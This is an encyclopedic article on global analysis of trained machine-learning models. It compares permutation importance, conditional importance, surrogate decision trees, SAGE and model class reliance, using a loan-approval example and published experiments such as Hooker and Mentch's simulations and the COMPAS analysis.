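# Global analysis of machine-learning models: permutation importance, decision trees, rule lists, Bayesian networks and activation maximisation compared

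## What does it mean to analyse a trained model as a whole?

Global analysis of a machine-learning model is the study of how a trained model behaves across all its inputs, rather than why it produced a single output, such as the refusal of one loan application. It is part of interpretable machine learning, or explainable AI. Many accurate models have so many learned parameters that reading them one by one gives little idea of what the model does. Global methods return something smaller that a person can read. Permutation importance gives a score for each input variable. Decision trees, rule lists and Bayesian networks can serve as simplified copies of the model, and activation maximisation produces artificial inputs to which part of a neural network responds strongly.

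### A model as a function

A bank might train a model on its past loans. Each loan is one example, made up of the borrower's features (input variables such as age, income and debt-to-income ratio) and a label that records whether the borrower repaid. The model is a function f that takes a list of feature values x and returns an output f(x), here a prediction of repayment or default. The bank uses this prediction to decide whether to approve an application.

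Training selects this function from a class of candidates H, for instance all neural networks of a certain shape. Burkart and Huber (2020), in *A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning*, write the task as a minimisation over n training examples:

f = the h in H with the smallest value of (1/n) Σ L(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the true label of example i, and L is the loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is. For yes-or-no predictions, the loss can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so the average loss is the error rate. For numerical predictions, the loss is often the squared difference between the prediction and the true value.

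A flexible model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so developers judge it on held-out data, which are examples not used in training. If f is wrong on 15 of 100 held-out loans, its estimated error is 0.15 and its estimated accuracy is 85 percent. The analysis starts after this evaluation and does not change f.

### One decision or all of them

An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why, while the bank's risk department or a regulator wants to know how the model treats applicants in general. *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) uses a loan model to show how the two questions are related. For a local explanation, Koriche and Bounia choose a small set of features and ask how likely the model is to give the same decision to a random applicant who matches the refused one on those features. For a global explanation, they also draw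 the applicant whose decision is being explained at random, so the global measure is the average of the local one.

Suppose the model approves an application only when income is high and debt is low. Half of all applicants have a high income and, independently of that, half have low debt. The model refuses everyone with a low income, so for them income alone determines the decision and its local score is 1. For applicants with a high income, the decision depends on debt, so the local score of income is only 0.5. The global score of income is the average, 0.75, while income and debt together score 1. Age scores 0.625 even though the model ignores it, because two random applicants receive the same decision with probability (1/4)² + (3/4)² = 0.625. "Your income was too low" therefore fully explains one applicant's refusal but leaves out the model's use of debt.

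Conversely, debt in the same example matters to the model as a whole but is locally irrelevant for everyone with a low income. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, call a feature globally irrelevant to f if changing it never changes the output, and locally irrelevant at an input if this holds in the neighbourhood of that input. An analyst who looked only at low-income applicants would be wrong to leave debt out of the description of the model.

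"All inputs" needs a qualification, because some possible inputs, such as an applicant aged 300, are irrelevant to the task. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (2026) defines a global explanation relative to a region of inputs that matters for the task, such as those on which people intend to use the model. In practice, the region is usually a data set and the result is an average over it. The textbook chapter *Methods Overview* also describes global methods this way. Activation maximisation fits this description poorly because it involves no averaging. It counts as global because its result describes part of the network rather than how the model handles a particular input.

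### Analysis after training and models readable by design

Some models are short enough to understand just by reading them. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a researcher who predicts pupils' mathematics grades from their grades in Portuguese. Her linear model has two parameters. The first, 10.46, is the predicted mathematics grade of a pupil with an average Portuguese grade, and the second, 0.77, is the change in the prediction for each additional point in Portuguese. She then trains a three-layer neural network on all the available features. The mean squared error on test data falls from 16.0 to 8.9, but she can't interpret any single weight in the network this way, because its effect depends on all the others.

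The researcher can accept the simpler model, or keep the network and analyse it after training, which is called post-hoc analysis. Researchers disagree about how much less accurate the simpler model is. Burkart and Huber cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who denies that deep networks generally perform better on structured data with meaningful features. Loan applications are this kind of data, so a bank has reason to try a readable model first.

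A decision tree can belong to either approach. If the bank trains a tree on the repayment labels and lends by it, the tree is the model. If the bank goes on lending by f and trains the tree to reproduce the outputs of f, the tree is a surrogate, a simple and readable model that imitates a complex one. In Burkart and Huber's formulation the two training tasks differ in one term. A surrogate g minimises

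(1/n) Σ L(g(xᵢ), f(xᵢ))

with the model's output f(xᵢ) in the place of the true label yᵢ. The first tree states exactly how the bank decides. The second is an approximation, and some applicants will receive a decision that contradicts it.

### Access to the model, and what comes back

An outside auditor may have only black-box access to a model, which means they can submit applications and see the decisions, but nothing more. Permutation importance and surrogate training need no other access to the model, so they work the same way on a neural network, a forest of decision trees or a scoring service whose owner keeps the code secret. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, distinguish an analyst who can query the model at will from one who has only a fixed record of past decisions. The second analyst cannot test the model on applications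 outside that record.

Activation maximisation generally needs access to the model's internals. It keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the input step by step along the gradient, the direction in which the chosen unit's activation rises fastest. A unit here is any part of the network with a single activation value, such as a neuron.

Each line of work began with a model that its users could not interpret. In the mid-1990s, Craven and Shavlik presented TREPAN in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*. This algorithm queries a neural network and builds a decision tree from the answers. Breiman introduced permutation importance in *Random Forests* (2001) for a model that combines the votes of many trees, which he called "impenetrable" to simple interpretation. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues named activation maximisation in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep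 Network* (2009) and tried it on networks trained on handwritten digits and small patches of natural images.

The results take very different forms. The table includes inversion, a method related to activation maximisation that starts from the activations or outputs that a particular input produced.

| Method | What the reader receives | Access to the model | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | A score per feature: the rise in error after shuffling that feature's values among the examples | Black-box | Examples with true labels |
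| Decision tree as surrogate | A branching series of questions that ends in an output | Black-box | Examples; no true labels |
| Rule list as surrogate | If-then rules in order, of which the first that applies decides | Black-box | Examples; no true labels |
| Bayesian network as surrogate | A directed graph of variables without cycles, with a probability table for each variable given its parents | Black-box | Examples; no true labels |
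| Activation maximisation | A synthetic input; for an image network, a picture known as a feature visualisation | Internals | None strictly necessary |
| Inversion | A reconstructed input | Usually internals | The activations or outputs of the original input |

For the loan model, the first row might yield "income 0.12, debt 0.09, age 0.00". This ranks the features but doesn't show whether each one raises or lowers the model's output. A tree or a rule list would show the direction and the thresholds, but might get them wrong. A synthetic input would be an imaginary applicant, a row of numbers that is harder to judge by eye than a picture.

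### Fidelity and accuracy

How far a reader can rely on a surrogate depends on its fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match those of the model it copies on a stated set of inputs. Where both give a yes-or-no decision, fidelity is a simple proportion:

fidelity = (number of inputs on which g and f agree) / (number of inputs)

Suppose the bank runs 100 held-out applications through f and through a surrogate tree g, and the two give the same decision on 92 of them. The fidelity of the tree on these applications is 0.92. Calculating fidelity doesn't require the true labels, so the bank can do it on the day the applications arrive, years before it learns who repaid. The fidelity may be different for another set of applications.

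Accuracy compares outputs with the true labels. Suppose f is right on 85 of the 100 cases. The tree differs from f on 8 cases, and since only two decisions are possible, exactly one of the two models is right in each. If f is right on 6 of them and the tree on 2, the tree's accuracy is 85 − 6 + 2 = 81 percent. It would be 77 percent if f were right on all 8, and 93 percent if the tree were. A surrogate can therefore be more accurate than the model it describes, but it misdescribes f wherever it corrects one of f's errors. If the model has learned to refuse good borrowers of a certain kind, a faithful surrogate has to refuse them too.

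Craven and Shavlik measured both accuracy and fidelity on test examples. On a heart-disease data set, the network was right in 84.5 percent of cases and the extracted tree in 81.8 percent, with a fidelity of 94.1 percent. On a task of recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, the network reached 90.6 percent accuracy and the tree 87.6 percent, but fidelity was only 85.7 percent. The promoter tree matched the correct labels more often than it matched the network's predictions, so although it classified well, it described the network less closely than its accuracy would suggest.

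### What the model relies on and what matters in the world

*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) notes that "by default, XAI explains the model, not the world." For example, if an analysis finds that the bank's model relies heavily on income, this does not show that income determines which borrowers repay.

Part of the trouble is that "important" has several meanings, which Raskutti and colleagues sort by asking what would make a feature irrelevant. The output of the function f may never depend on it. It may be statistically unrelated to the outcome, either on its own or once the other features are known. Leaving it out may not reduce the best available model's accuracy. Or changing it in reality may have no effect on the outcome. Suppose that people with a savings account repay more often, but only because they earn more. The account is then statistically related to repayment, but it adds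 nothing once income is known and has no causal effect, so opening accounts for applicants would not make them more likely to repay. The trained model may still use it as a partial proxy for income. Conversely, a steady job may affect repayment only through income, so a model that already has income gains little from it, although giving someone a job would greatly change their chance of repaying. *FADO* (2026) includes a similar case among its small causal models, in which a feature has low importance for prediction but a large effect when someone manipulates it.

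Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) showed in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that which method does better depends on the question. They compared two versions of Shapley values, a technique that divides a model's output among its features. One version breaks the correlations between features and the other preserves them. With a model of loan default, they reset each applicant's features to the average in the order given by each version. The version that breaks correlations lowered the predicted risk much faster, because it credits only features that the model uses. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The version that preserves correlations recovered more of the true genes, because it also credits genes that a sparse model leaves out when it uses a correlated gene instead. For the same reason, it credits body mass index in a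 model of mortality that never received body mass index as an input. This may help a scientist looking for candidates to test, but an auditor would be mistaken to take it as a description of the model.

Another obstacle is that several models may predict equally well. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, study the Rashomon set, which contains all the models of a given class that predict almost as well as the best one. One model in the set may rely on a feature that another hardly uses, and the data alone give no reason to prefer either. The bank's model belongs to such a set, and a second team with the same loans might have arrived at a different member. Fisher and colleagues also prefer the term "model reliance" to "importance", which other authors use for statistical inference as well as for prediction. "Model reliance" refers specifically to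 how much a prediction model relies on a feature for its accuracy.

Under some conditions a model does provide evidence about the world. Freiesleben and colleagues note that the best possible predictor under squared error is the average outcome for each combination of features. A model close to this ideal carries information about the data, which a suitable method can extract along with a margin of error. In their school example, the expected mathematics grade is well determined for pupils with Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 and very uncertain outside that range. They limit the claim to associations, since causes require further assumptions. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) is stricter about claims beyond associations, and argues that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it are not enough to support a claim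 about the structure of the phenomenon. The bank's data are also limited, because it knows who repaid only among the people it lent to. Even a perfect predictor on its records would describe past borrowers, and the people it turned away might have behaved differently.

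## How does permutation importance score a feature, and when does the score mislead?

Permutation importance scores a feature by shuffling its values among the examples and measuring how many more mistakes the model makes. For example, a model that predicts repayment from income should make more mistakes when each applicant's income is replaced with another applicant's.

### The procedure

Breiman designed the calculation for random forests, in which each tree trains on its own random sample of the examples. The sample leaves out about a third of them, called the tree's out-of-bag examples. After growing each tree, Breiman shuffled the values of one feature among its out-of-bag examples, ran those examples down the tree and saved the tree's votes. He repeated this for every feature. Once all the trees were grown, he compared each example's true label with the class that received the most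 votes. A feature's score was the percentage by which the error rate with that feature shuffled exceeded the out-of-bag error rate with all features intact.

One of his data sets contained the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues, and the forest had to predict each member's party. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error. A forest trained on that vote alone had a test error of 4.3 percent, about the same as with all 16.

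The idea does not depend on trees. For any model f, the steps are:

1. Run f on a set of labelled examples and compute its average loss.
2. Shuffle the values of feature j among the examples.
3. Run f on the altered examples and compute the average loss against the original labels.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new shuffles and average the results.
6. Restore the column and move on to the next feature.

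Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), in *xplainfi*, write the score as a difference between two expected losses:

PFIⱼ = E[L(y, f(x̃ⱼ, x₋ⱼ))] − E[L(y, f(x))]

Here x₋ⱼ stands for all the features except j, and x̃ⱼ is a value of feature j taken from a random example. If the bank's model is wrong on 15 of 100 held-out loans, and on 27 on average after shuffling income, the score of income is 0.12. The shuffled column keeps the same mean and spread, but it is no longer connected with the labels or the other columns. The model stays fixed, so each shuffle needs only one more run through the data.

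A single shuffle may by chance give many applicants an income close to their own, which is why step 5 is needed. Fisher and colleagues avoid this randomness by combining each example with the feature value of every other example. For 100 loans, this makes 100 × 99 = 9,900 combinations. A version that needs less computation splits the examples into two halves and swaps the feature values between them.

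Neither version shows how much the score would change if the bank retrained its model on other loans. Burk and colleagues distinguish three things an importance score can describe: one fitted model, the learning procedure that produced it, and the best possible predictor of the outcome. An auditor of the bank's model needs a score for the fitted model. A researcher studying the learning procedure has to retrain on resampled data. For this, Burk and colleagues cite a recommendation of 10 to 15 rounds, with a t-test that corrects for the overlap between the samples.

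The score also depends on whether it is computed on training or held-out data. Suppose the model has partly memorised its training loans by their application numbers. Shuffling the numbers raises the error on the training loans, so the feature looks important. On held-out loans the numbers don't help the model predict, so shuffling them barely changes the error and the score is close to zero. Scores on training data therefore include what the model has memorised, while scores on held-out data measure what helps it predict new cases. Each tree's out-of-bag examples serve as held-out data for that tree without reducing the training set. Fisher and colleagues prove that training data can be enough if the sample is large and the class of models is restricted, because the estimated score is then close to the true one for every model in the class.

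### The score of a linear model

For a linear model under squared loss, the score has a simple formula. Let

f(x) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + bₚxₚ

be fitted by least squares, with e = y − f(x) as the error on an example. Replacing xⱼ with x̃ⱼ changes the error to e + bⱼ(xⱼ − x̃ⱼ). The expected square of this is

E[e²] + 2bⱼE[e(xⱼ − x̃ⱼ)] + bⱼ²E[(xⱼ − x̃ⱼ)²]

The first term is the original loss, which the score subtracts. The second is zero, because least-squares errors average zero and are uncorrelated with the features, and x̃ⱼ comes from an unrelated example. In the third term, the expected squared difference between two independent draws from one distribution is twice its variance. This leaves

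PFIⱼ = 2bⱼ² Var(xⱼ)

A feature uniform between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12. With a coefficient of 1, its score is 2 × 1² × 1/12 = 0.167, and with a coefficient of 1.5, 2 × 1.5² × 1/12 = 0.375. The score rises with the square of the coefficient, so it does not show the sign and exaggerates differences between coefficients. It does not depend on the feature's units, because changing income from dollars to thousands of dollars multiplies the coefficient by 1,000 and divides the variance by 1,000².

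The formula contains no correlations between features, so when two features carry the same information, models that make the same predictions can give them different scores. Suppose the bank records both annual and monthly income, rescales each to a variance of 1, and predicts an outcome that rises by 1 for each unit of income. Since the two columns are identical, the model can give them the weights 1 and 0, ½ and ½, or even 2 and −1 without changing its predictions for real applicants. The importance scores, however, are 2 and 0 for the first model, 0.5 and 0.5 for the second, and 8 and 2 for the third. If the analyst shuffles both columns together, so that each applicant receives another person's pair of incomes, the joint score is 2 for all three models.

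*Learning Topological Features of Ẑ-invariants* (2026), a mathematical study that used permutation importance, warns that the score can understate a feature's importance when the model can get similar information from another feature, as in the model with equal weights. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds, however, that a redundant feature's score need not fall to zero as its correlation with another feature approaches 1. Breiman had earlier found redundancy in a diabetes data set. Feature 8 had the second-highest score, after feature 2, but adding it to a forest trained on feature 2 alone reduced the error only from 29.7 to 29.4 percent. Adding feature 6, which ranked third, reduced it to 26.4 percent. Ranking features by their separate scores is therefore a poor way to choose a small set.

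### Correlated features in flexible models

Correlation causes a different problem in models that can bend to fit the data. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, tested it on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They published a later version with Siyu Zhou in 2021. Their outcome depends on ten features, each uniform between 0 and 1:

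y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + ε

The noise ε has a standard deviation of only 0.1. All the features are independent except x₁ and x₂, whose correlation Hooker and Mentch controlled. They generated data sets of 2,000 observations and trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden nodes and a linear model on each. They then ranked the features by permutation importance on the training data and averaged the ranks over repeated simulations.

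Without correlation, all three models ranked the features in the order of their coefficients, with x₁ to x₅ tied. With a correlation of 0.9, the forest and the network ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅, which have the same coefficient, and often above x₉, which has a larger one. The linear model kept the correct order, as the formula predicts.

In a second experiment, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ to 0.8, so that both should rank below x₃, x₄ and x₅, and varied the number of observations from 100 to 5,000. In small samples, even modest correlations made the two features rank too high, especially in the out-of-bag scores. More data corrected this when the correlation was weak. When it was strong, more data helped, but the two features' average rank stayed at 5 or higher, above the 4 that the coefficients imply.

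Hooker and Mentch attribute misleading scores to extrapolation, which means making a model predict on inputs unlike any it was trained on. When x₁ and x₂ are strongly correlated, nearly all observations lie close to the diagonal of the square the two features span. Shuffling x₁ scatters the points over the whole square, including the corners where one feature is high and the other low. The model has seen almost no examples there, so its predictions depend on how it happens to extrapolate. In their example, a medical model has both sex and pregnancy status among its features, and shuffling pregnancy status makes it predict for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

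They use a simpler outcome, y = x₁ + ε, which x₂ does not affect, to show what a forest does in the empty corners. A decision tree divides the square into rectangles, called leaves, and predicts the average outcome of the training examples in each. The corner where x₁ is high and x₂ is low has hardly any examples, so a leaf that covers it must extend to an area that has some. It can extend along the bottom edge to examples where both features are low, or up the right-hand edge to examples where both are high. A tree with the first kind of leaf predicts a low outcome in the corner, although the true outcome there would be high.

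When an observation has high values of both features, permutation can replace its x₂ with a low value from another observation. The true outcome should not change, but every tree with the first kind of leaf lowers its prediction. The forest's error rises, so x₂ receives a positive score. If x₁ and x₂ were independent, training examples would cover the whole square and the leaves would stay small.

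Hooker and Mentch found a different pattern in neural networks, which don't have leaves. When they trained 100 networks on data of this kind, the predictions varied much more from network to network away from the diagonal than near it. These fluctuations can raise the apparent importance of either feature.

The result for networks may depend on how they are trained. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature test with other software. Permutation importance again overrated x₁ and x₂ for the forest, but the network's scores stayed close to those obtained with independent features. The network explained about 99 percent of the variance in new data, compared with 85 percent for the forest. A network that has learned an almost linear function may extrapolate correctly into the corners, so correlation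 between features alone doesn't show that a score is inflated.

When one feature is calculated from others, shuffling any of them creates impossible inputs. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) describes models that classify the flashes of light that cosmic particles produce in the atmosphere. One feature, the density of the image, is the logarithm of its brightness divided by the product of its width and length. Shuffling density, brightness, width or length produces records that violate this definition. Using held-out data does not help, because the shuffling itself creates the impossible records.

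### Other ways to remove a feature's information

The new value can come from the distribution of feature j among examples whose other features are the same. The rise in error is then the feature's conditional importance:

CFIⱼ = E[L(y, f(x̃ⱼ, x₋ⱼ))] − E[L(y, f(x))], with x̃ⱼ drawn from p(xⱼ | x₋ⱼ)

For a linear model, this replaces the variance in the earlier formula with the variance that remains in xⱼ once the other features are known. In the ten-feature test with a correlation of 0.9, Borgonovo and colleagues calculate that the score of x₁ under the true function should fall from 0.167 to 0.033, even though its coefficient is still 1. The score falls because x₁ can mostly be predicted from x₂, so the replacement value is usually close to the original.

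Conditional importance therefore measures a different quantity from ordinary permutation importance, rather than estimating the same one more carefully. Fisher and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts promotion at work from age and wealth, which tend to rise together. The ordinary score for wealth measures how much the model relies on the wealth column, while the conditional score measures how much it relies on the information wealth adds to age.

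Suitable replacement values can be hard to find. With a few categorical features, the analyst can shuffle values among examples that match exactly on everything else. With many or continuous features, exact matches are rare, so Fisher and colleagues predict xⱼ from the other features, shuffle the residuals (the differences between actual and predicted values) and add them back to the predictions. This assumes that the residuals have the same distribution whatever the values of the other features. Burk and colleagues provide several alternatives, including a multivariate normal distribution, which is fast but limited to continuous features, and a type of random forest, which needs more computation but can also handle categorical features. An analyst can also condition on only some of the features, for example by drawing new debt values that fit an applicant's income but not necessarily their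 age.

Published scores may differ by a constant factor. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) defines the conditional score with a factor of ½, which cancels the 2 in the linear formula.

Knockoffs are synthetic copies of the features. The procedure constructs them without using the labels and ensures that swapping any feature with its copy leaves the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged. A knockoff of income therefore fits the applicant's other features but adds no information about repayment. Statisticians introduced knockoffs to select features while limiting the share of false discoveries. An analyst can also replace a feature with its knockoff and measure the rise in the model's error, which gives a conditional importance score with a significance test.

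The analyst can also train a second model without the feature and compare the two losses, a method known as leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO). Neither model has to extrapolate, because the inputs aren't altered. But as Fisher and colleagues point out, comparing two models doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature. If the bank drops annual income and retrains, the new model can use monthly income instead and predict just as well, even if the old one used only annual income. In a variant of the method, the analyst shuffles the column before retraining, which turns the feature into noise but keeps the number of columns the same.

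Hooker and Mentch prove that, for linear models, conditional importance and both kinds of retraining give essentially the same ranking. In their simulation, this also held for forests and networks, apart from random variation. All these scores fall as x₁ and x₂ become more correlated, which they call the compensation effect.

They also compared the methods on real data, using a forest that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature ranked high by out-of-bag permutation but low when they shuffled it and retrained the forest. An analyst who kept only the top features by the first method might have chosen temperature instead of the year, which could have harmed later analysis.

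Other scores use Shapley values to divide the model's performance among the features. The best-known global version is SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance. Let v(S) be the reduction in loss, compared with a constant prediction, when the model receives only the features in S and its predictions are averaged over the others. SAGE adds the features one at a time, records how much each one increases v, and averages these increases over all possible orders. The scores add up to the total reduction in loss, which permutation scores generally do not. With p features there are 2ᵖ sets, so software samples the orders.

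SAGE also has a version that breaks correlations and one that preserves them, so users must again choose between extrapolating and crediting unused features. In the income example, where the total is 1, suppose the model gives annual income a weight of 1 and monthly income a weight of 0. The version that breaks correlations assigns 1 to annual income and 0 to monthly income, while the version that preserves them assigns 0.5 to each.

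| Score | What the analyst changes | What the score measures | Two identical income columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | Values of the feature, taken from any example | This model's reliance on the feature, including on unlikely inputs | Depends on the model's weights |
| Conditional importance, including by knockoffs | Values of the feature, chosen to fit the other features | This model's reliance on what only this feature adds | 0 for each |
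| Leaving out and retraining | The training data, and so the model | What the learning procedure loses without the feature | 0 for each |
| SAGE | Which features the model receives, in many combinations | The feature's share of the model's total performance | Adds up to 1; the split depends on the version and sometimes on the weights |

### Detecting and restricting extrapolation

Retraining and conditional sampling can be slow, so it is useful to know when the ordinary score is good enough. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for random forests. A forest's prediction for an input x depends only on the training examples that share a leaf with x. Foote and Krizanc measure the average distance between x and these examples over all the trees:

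D(x) = Σₜ Σ_z d(x, z) / Σₜ |Lₜ(x)|

Lₜ(x) is the set of training examples in x's leaf in tree t, z runs over this set, and d is a distance such as Euclidean distance. If shuffling a feature moves x into a region without training examples, its leaf contains only distant examples and D(x) is large.

Shuffling even an independent feature produces some distance, so the test needs a baseline. Before training, Foote and Krizanc add a column of random numbers, independent of everything else. For each example, they compute D after shuffling the feature of interest and again after shuffling the random column, then average the differences. To see what differences arise by chance, they repeatedly swap the two values at random within each pair. The p-value is the share of these rounds that give a more extreme average than the original.

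In a simulation with eight features, only two of which were correlated, those two had permutation scores far above their conditional scores, and the test gave them p-values of 0.0001 to 0.0002. The six independent features had median p-values well above 0.5. The test also worked for two features equal to the sine and cosine of a random angle, which are uncorrelated but determine each other up to sign. When the data had two blocks of three correlated features and two independent features, permutation importance ranked the independent features last, while conditional importance ranked them first. The test flagged the six correlated features.

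Distances become less informative as the number of features grows. In data sets of 50 to 150 observations, the p-values of dependent features rose well before there were 250 features. Gene-expression data can have thousands of features. For a prostate-cancer data set, Foote and Krizanc kept the 630 genes with the highest variance and combined them into seven components before testing. Three components had both the largest gaps between the two scores and the lowest p-values, but the evidence was weak because there were only 34 test patients.

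An auditor cannot run the test on a finished model through black-box access, because it requires the training data, access to the leaves and a model trained with the extra column. The test also detects distance from the training data rather than error, and a model may extrapolate correctly.

Borgonovo and colleagues restrict the shuffle instead. They start from the residual method of Fisher and colleagues, which can still produce impossible values. With two features between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.95, some of the new points fell outside that range. Their remedy transforms the data first:

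1. Replace each value of each feature with the value at the same rank in a standard normal distribution. The median becomes 0, for instance.
2. Predict the transformed feature j from the other transformed features, and compute the residuals.
3. Shuffle the residuals and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back into values at the same ranks in the original feature.

The last step can only return values within the observed range. Borgonovo and colleagues prove that the new examples follow the same distribution as the originals if the features become jointly normal after step 1, a condition called a Gaussian copula. In a second version, they generate knockoffs in place of steps 2 and 3.

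They also relate the scores to total sensitivity indices, which engineers use to study computer simulations. The total index τⱼ is the variance that remains in the output, on average, once every feature except j is fixed. It can also be written as

τⱼ = ½ E[(f(x̃ⱼ, x₋ⱼ) − f(x))²]

with x̃ⱼ drawn to fit the other features. If the model predicts perfectly and the loss is the squared error, the original loss is zero and the loss after replacement is the expectation in this formula. Conditional importance is then exactly 2τⱼ. The factor of 2 arises as in the linear case, because two independent draws differ by twice the variance on average. Ordinary permutation importance equals twice a similar index in which x̃ⱼ ignores the other features. For imperfect models the equality is only a guide.

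Restricting the shuffle greatly changed the scores on the Boston housing data, which contain 506 records with 13 features and house values in thousands of dollars. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression that included the products of pairs of features. It explained about 92 percent of the variance in the test data. With ordinary shuffling, the most important feature was ZN, the share of residential land zoned for large plots, with a score of about 220. The restricted shuffle reduced that score to about 0.72 and the crime rate's score from about 95 to 0.65. Access to highways and the property-tax rate then ranked highest.

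A score of 220 should look suspicious even without the second calculation. House values in the data have a variance of about 84, so always predicting the average would give a squared error of about 84. Shuffling ZN made the regression far worse than that. Products of features can become very large for combinations that never occur together, and nothing in the regression limits its predictions.

A random forest is safer when extrapolating, because it averages outcomes from the training data and can't predict a value outside their range. Extrapolation had little effect on the forest's scores for Boston housing, but in the ten-feature test the forest was the model that went wrong. Model types therefore can't be ranked in general by how far their scores can be trusted.

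The restricted scores are uncertain too. With knockoffs, the score of ZN was still 54. The two restricted methods are meant to respect the same dependence between features, but their scores for ZN differed by a factor of 75, and the proof for both applies only if the Gaussian copula describes the data. Borgonovo and colleagues also plot the model's predictions before and after each shuffle. With ordinary shuffling, the plot had a long tail of extreme predictions, which almost disappeared with the restricted shuffle. An analyst can make this check for any model with little extra work.

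### The case for the unrestricted score

The ordinary score includes the predictions of f on unlikely inputs. Hooker and Mentch's forest does use x₂ in that region, since its prediction changes when x₂ changes. The score therefore describes the forest correctly, but it is wrong as a description of the process that generated the data, which does not depend on x₂. An auditor may want to know how the model behaves on unlikely inputs, especially if the bank will later receive applications with unusual combinations of features.

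If a model uses both annual and monthly income, the conditional score of each is zero, which a reader could take to mean that the model ignores income. With ordinary shuffling, a feature that the model ignores always scores exactly zero, so any other score proves that the model uses the feature. A score of zero does not prove that the model ignores it, because shuffling can improve some predictions and worsen others, leaving the average loss unchanged. For the related index based on squared changes in the output, Borgonovo and colleagues note that zero occurs only if the model does not depend on the feature.

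*Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) uses the ordinary permutation score to test whether trained models rely on a feature that is correlated with one the simulated outcome depends on, but that the outcome does not itself depend on. The models relied on this feature less as the sample grew. For the importance analysis itself, the paper still recommends conditional sampling when working with real, finite data.

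Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object to both scores. They want to describe the fitted function itself, so they consider understating a feature with a large effect on the output as bad as extrapolating. If two correlated features have large coefficients, conditional importance is low for both. But someone may later change one without the other, and then the coefficients, unlike the conditional scores, show how the output will change.

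Their alternative makes small changes to a feature near real examples, adds up the resulting changes in the output along paths through the data, and takes the variance of the totals. It doesn't need a second model or inputs far from the real examples. In their tests, it agreed with permutation and Shapley rankings when the model extrapolated well, and was more reliable when the model didn't. Like the other methods, it can't show how the model behaves where there are no data.

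An auditor can reasonably calculate both the ordinary and the conditional scores. If both are high, the model relies on information that only this feature provides. If only the ordinary score is high, the feature may be redundant or the model may be extrapolating, and the plot of predictions helps tell the two apart.

### Importance across many good models

Fisher and colleagues extend the score from one model to the whole Rashomon set of almost equally good models. They define the set by a class of models F, a reference model f_ref that predicts well, and a tolerance ε:

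R(ε) = {f in F : E[L(f)] ≤ E[L(f_ref)] + ε}

They measure the reliance of each model on a feature as a ratio:

MR(f) = (expected loss after switching the feature's values) / (original expected loss)

A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means the loss doubles. The bank's model, whose error rises from 0.15 to 0.27, has a reliance of 1.8 on income. Model class reliance is the interval from the smallest to the largest MR in the Rashomon set. A low upper end means that no good model in the class relies much on the feature, so the analyst can discard it with little increase in loss. If the lower end is high, every good model relies heavily on it. With identical columns for annual and monthly income, the interval for each starts at 1, because a model can always use the other.

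Fisher and colleagues applied this to COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to assess defendants' risk of reoffending. They could not examine the system, but had its violent-recidivism scores for 3,373 defendants in Broward County, Florida. They trained a flexible class of models to predict these scores from age, number of prior offences, whether the current charge was a felony, race and sex. They used 500 defendants for training and the rest for analysis, and set ε to 10 percent of the cross-validated loss.

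The reference model's reliance on race and sex together was 1.09. The interval for well-performing models ran from 1.00 to 1.56, so shuffling these two features could increase such a model's loss by at most 56 percent. The reference model's reliance on age, prior offences and felony charge was 2.78, and the interval ran from 1.77 to 3.61. After allowing for sampling error, the upper limit for race and sex was 1.73 and the lower limit for the other three was 1.62. Fisher and colleagues conclude that race and sex played at most a modest role in the COMPAS score and mattered less than the other features.

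Applying the intervals to COMPAS itself requires assuming that the model class contains a well-performing model that relies on each group of features as much as COMPAS does. In simulations that tested a similar assumption by fitting linear models to increasingly curved relationships, the intervals contained the true reliance at the intended rate up to moderate curvature, but not beyond it. The division of features is also debatable, because arrest rates differ between racial groups and the number of prior offences can therefore act as a proxy for race. Low reliance on the race column thus does not settle whether the system is fair.

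Finding the ends of the interval is an optimisation problem. Fisher and colleagues solved it for linear and kernel models but left it unsolved for neural networks. For some simpler model classes, researchers can now list large numbers of good models. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compared feature rankings from the single best tree with rankings from 10,000 near-optimal ones, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Agreement was 0.71 on a diabetes data set, 0.02 on one about steel annealing, and −0.22 on one about bank customers. When the best 100 trees were used instead of the single best, agreement rose to 0.89, 0.59 and 0.64.

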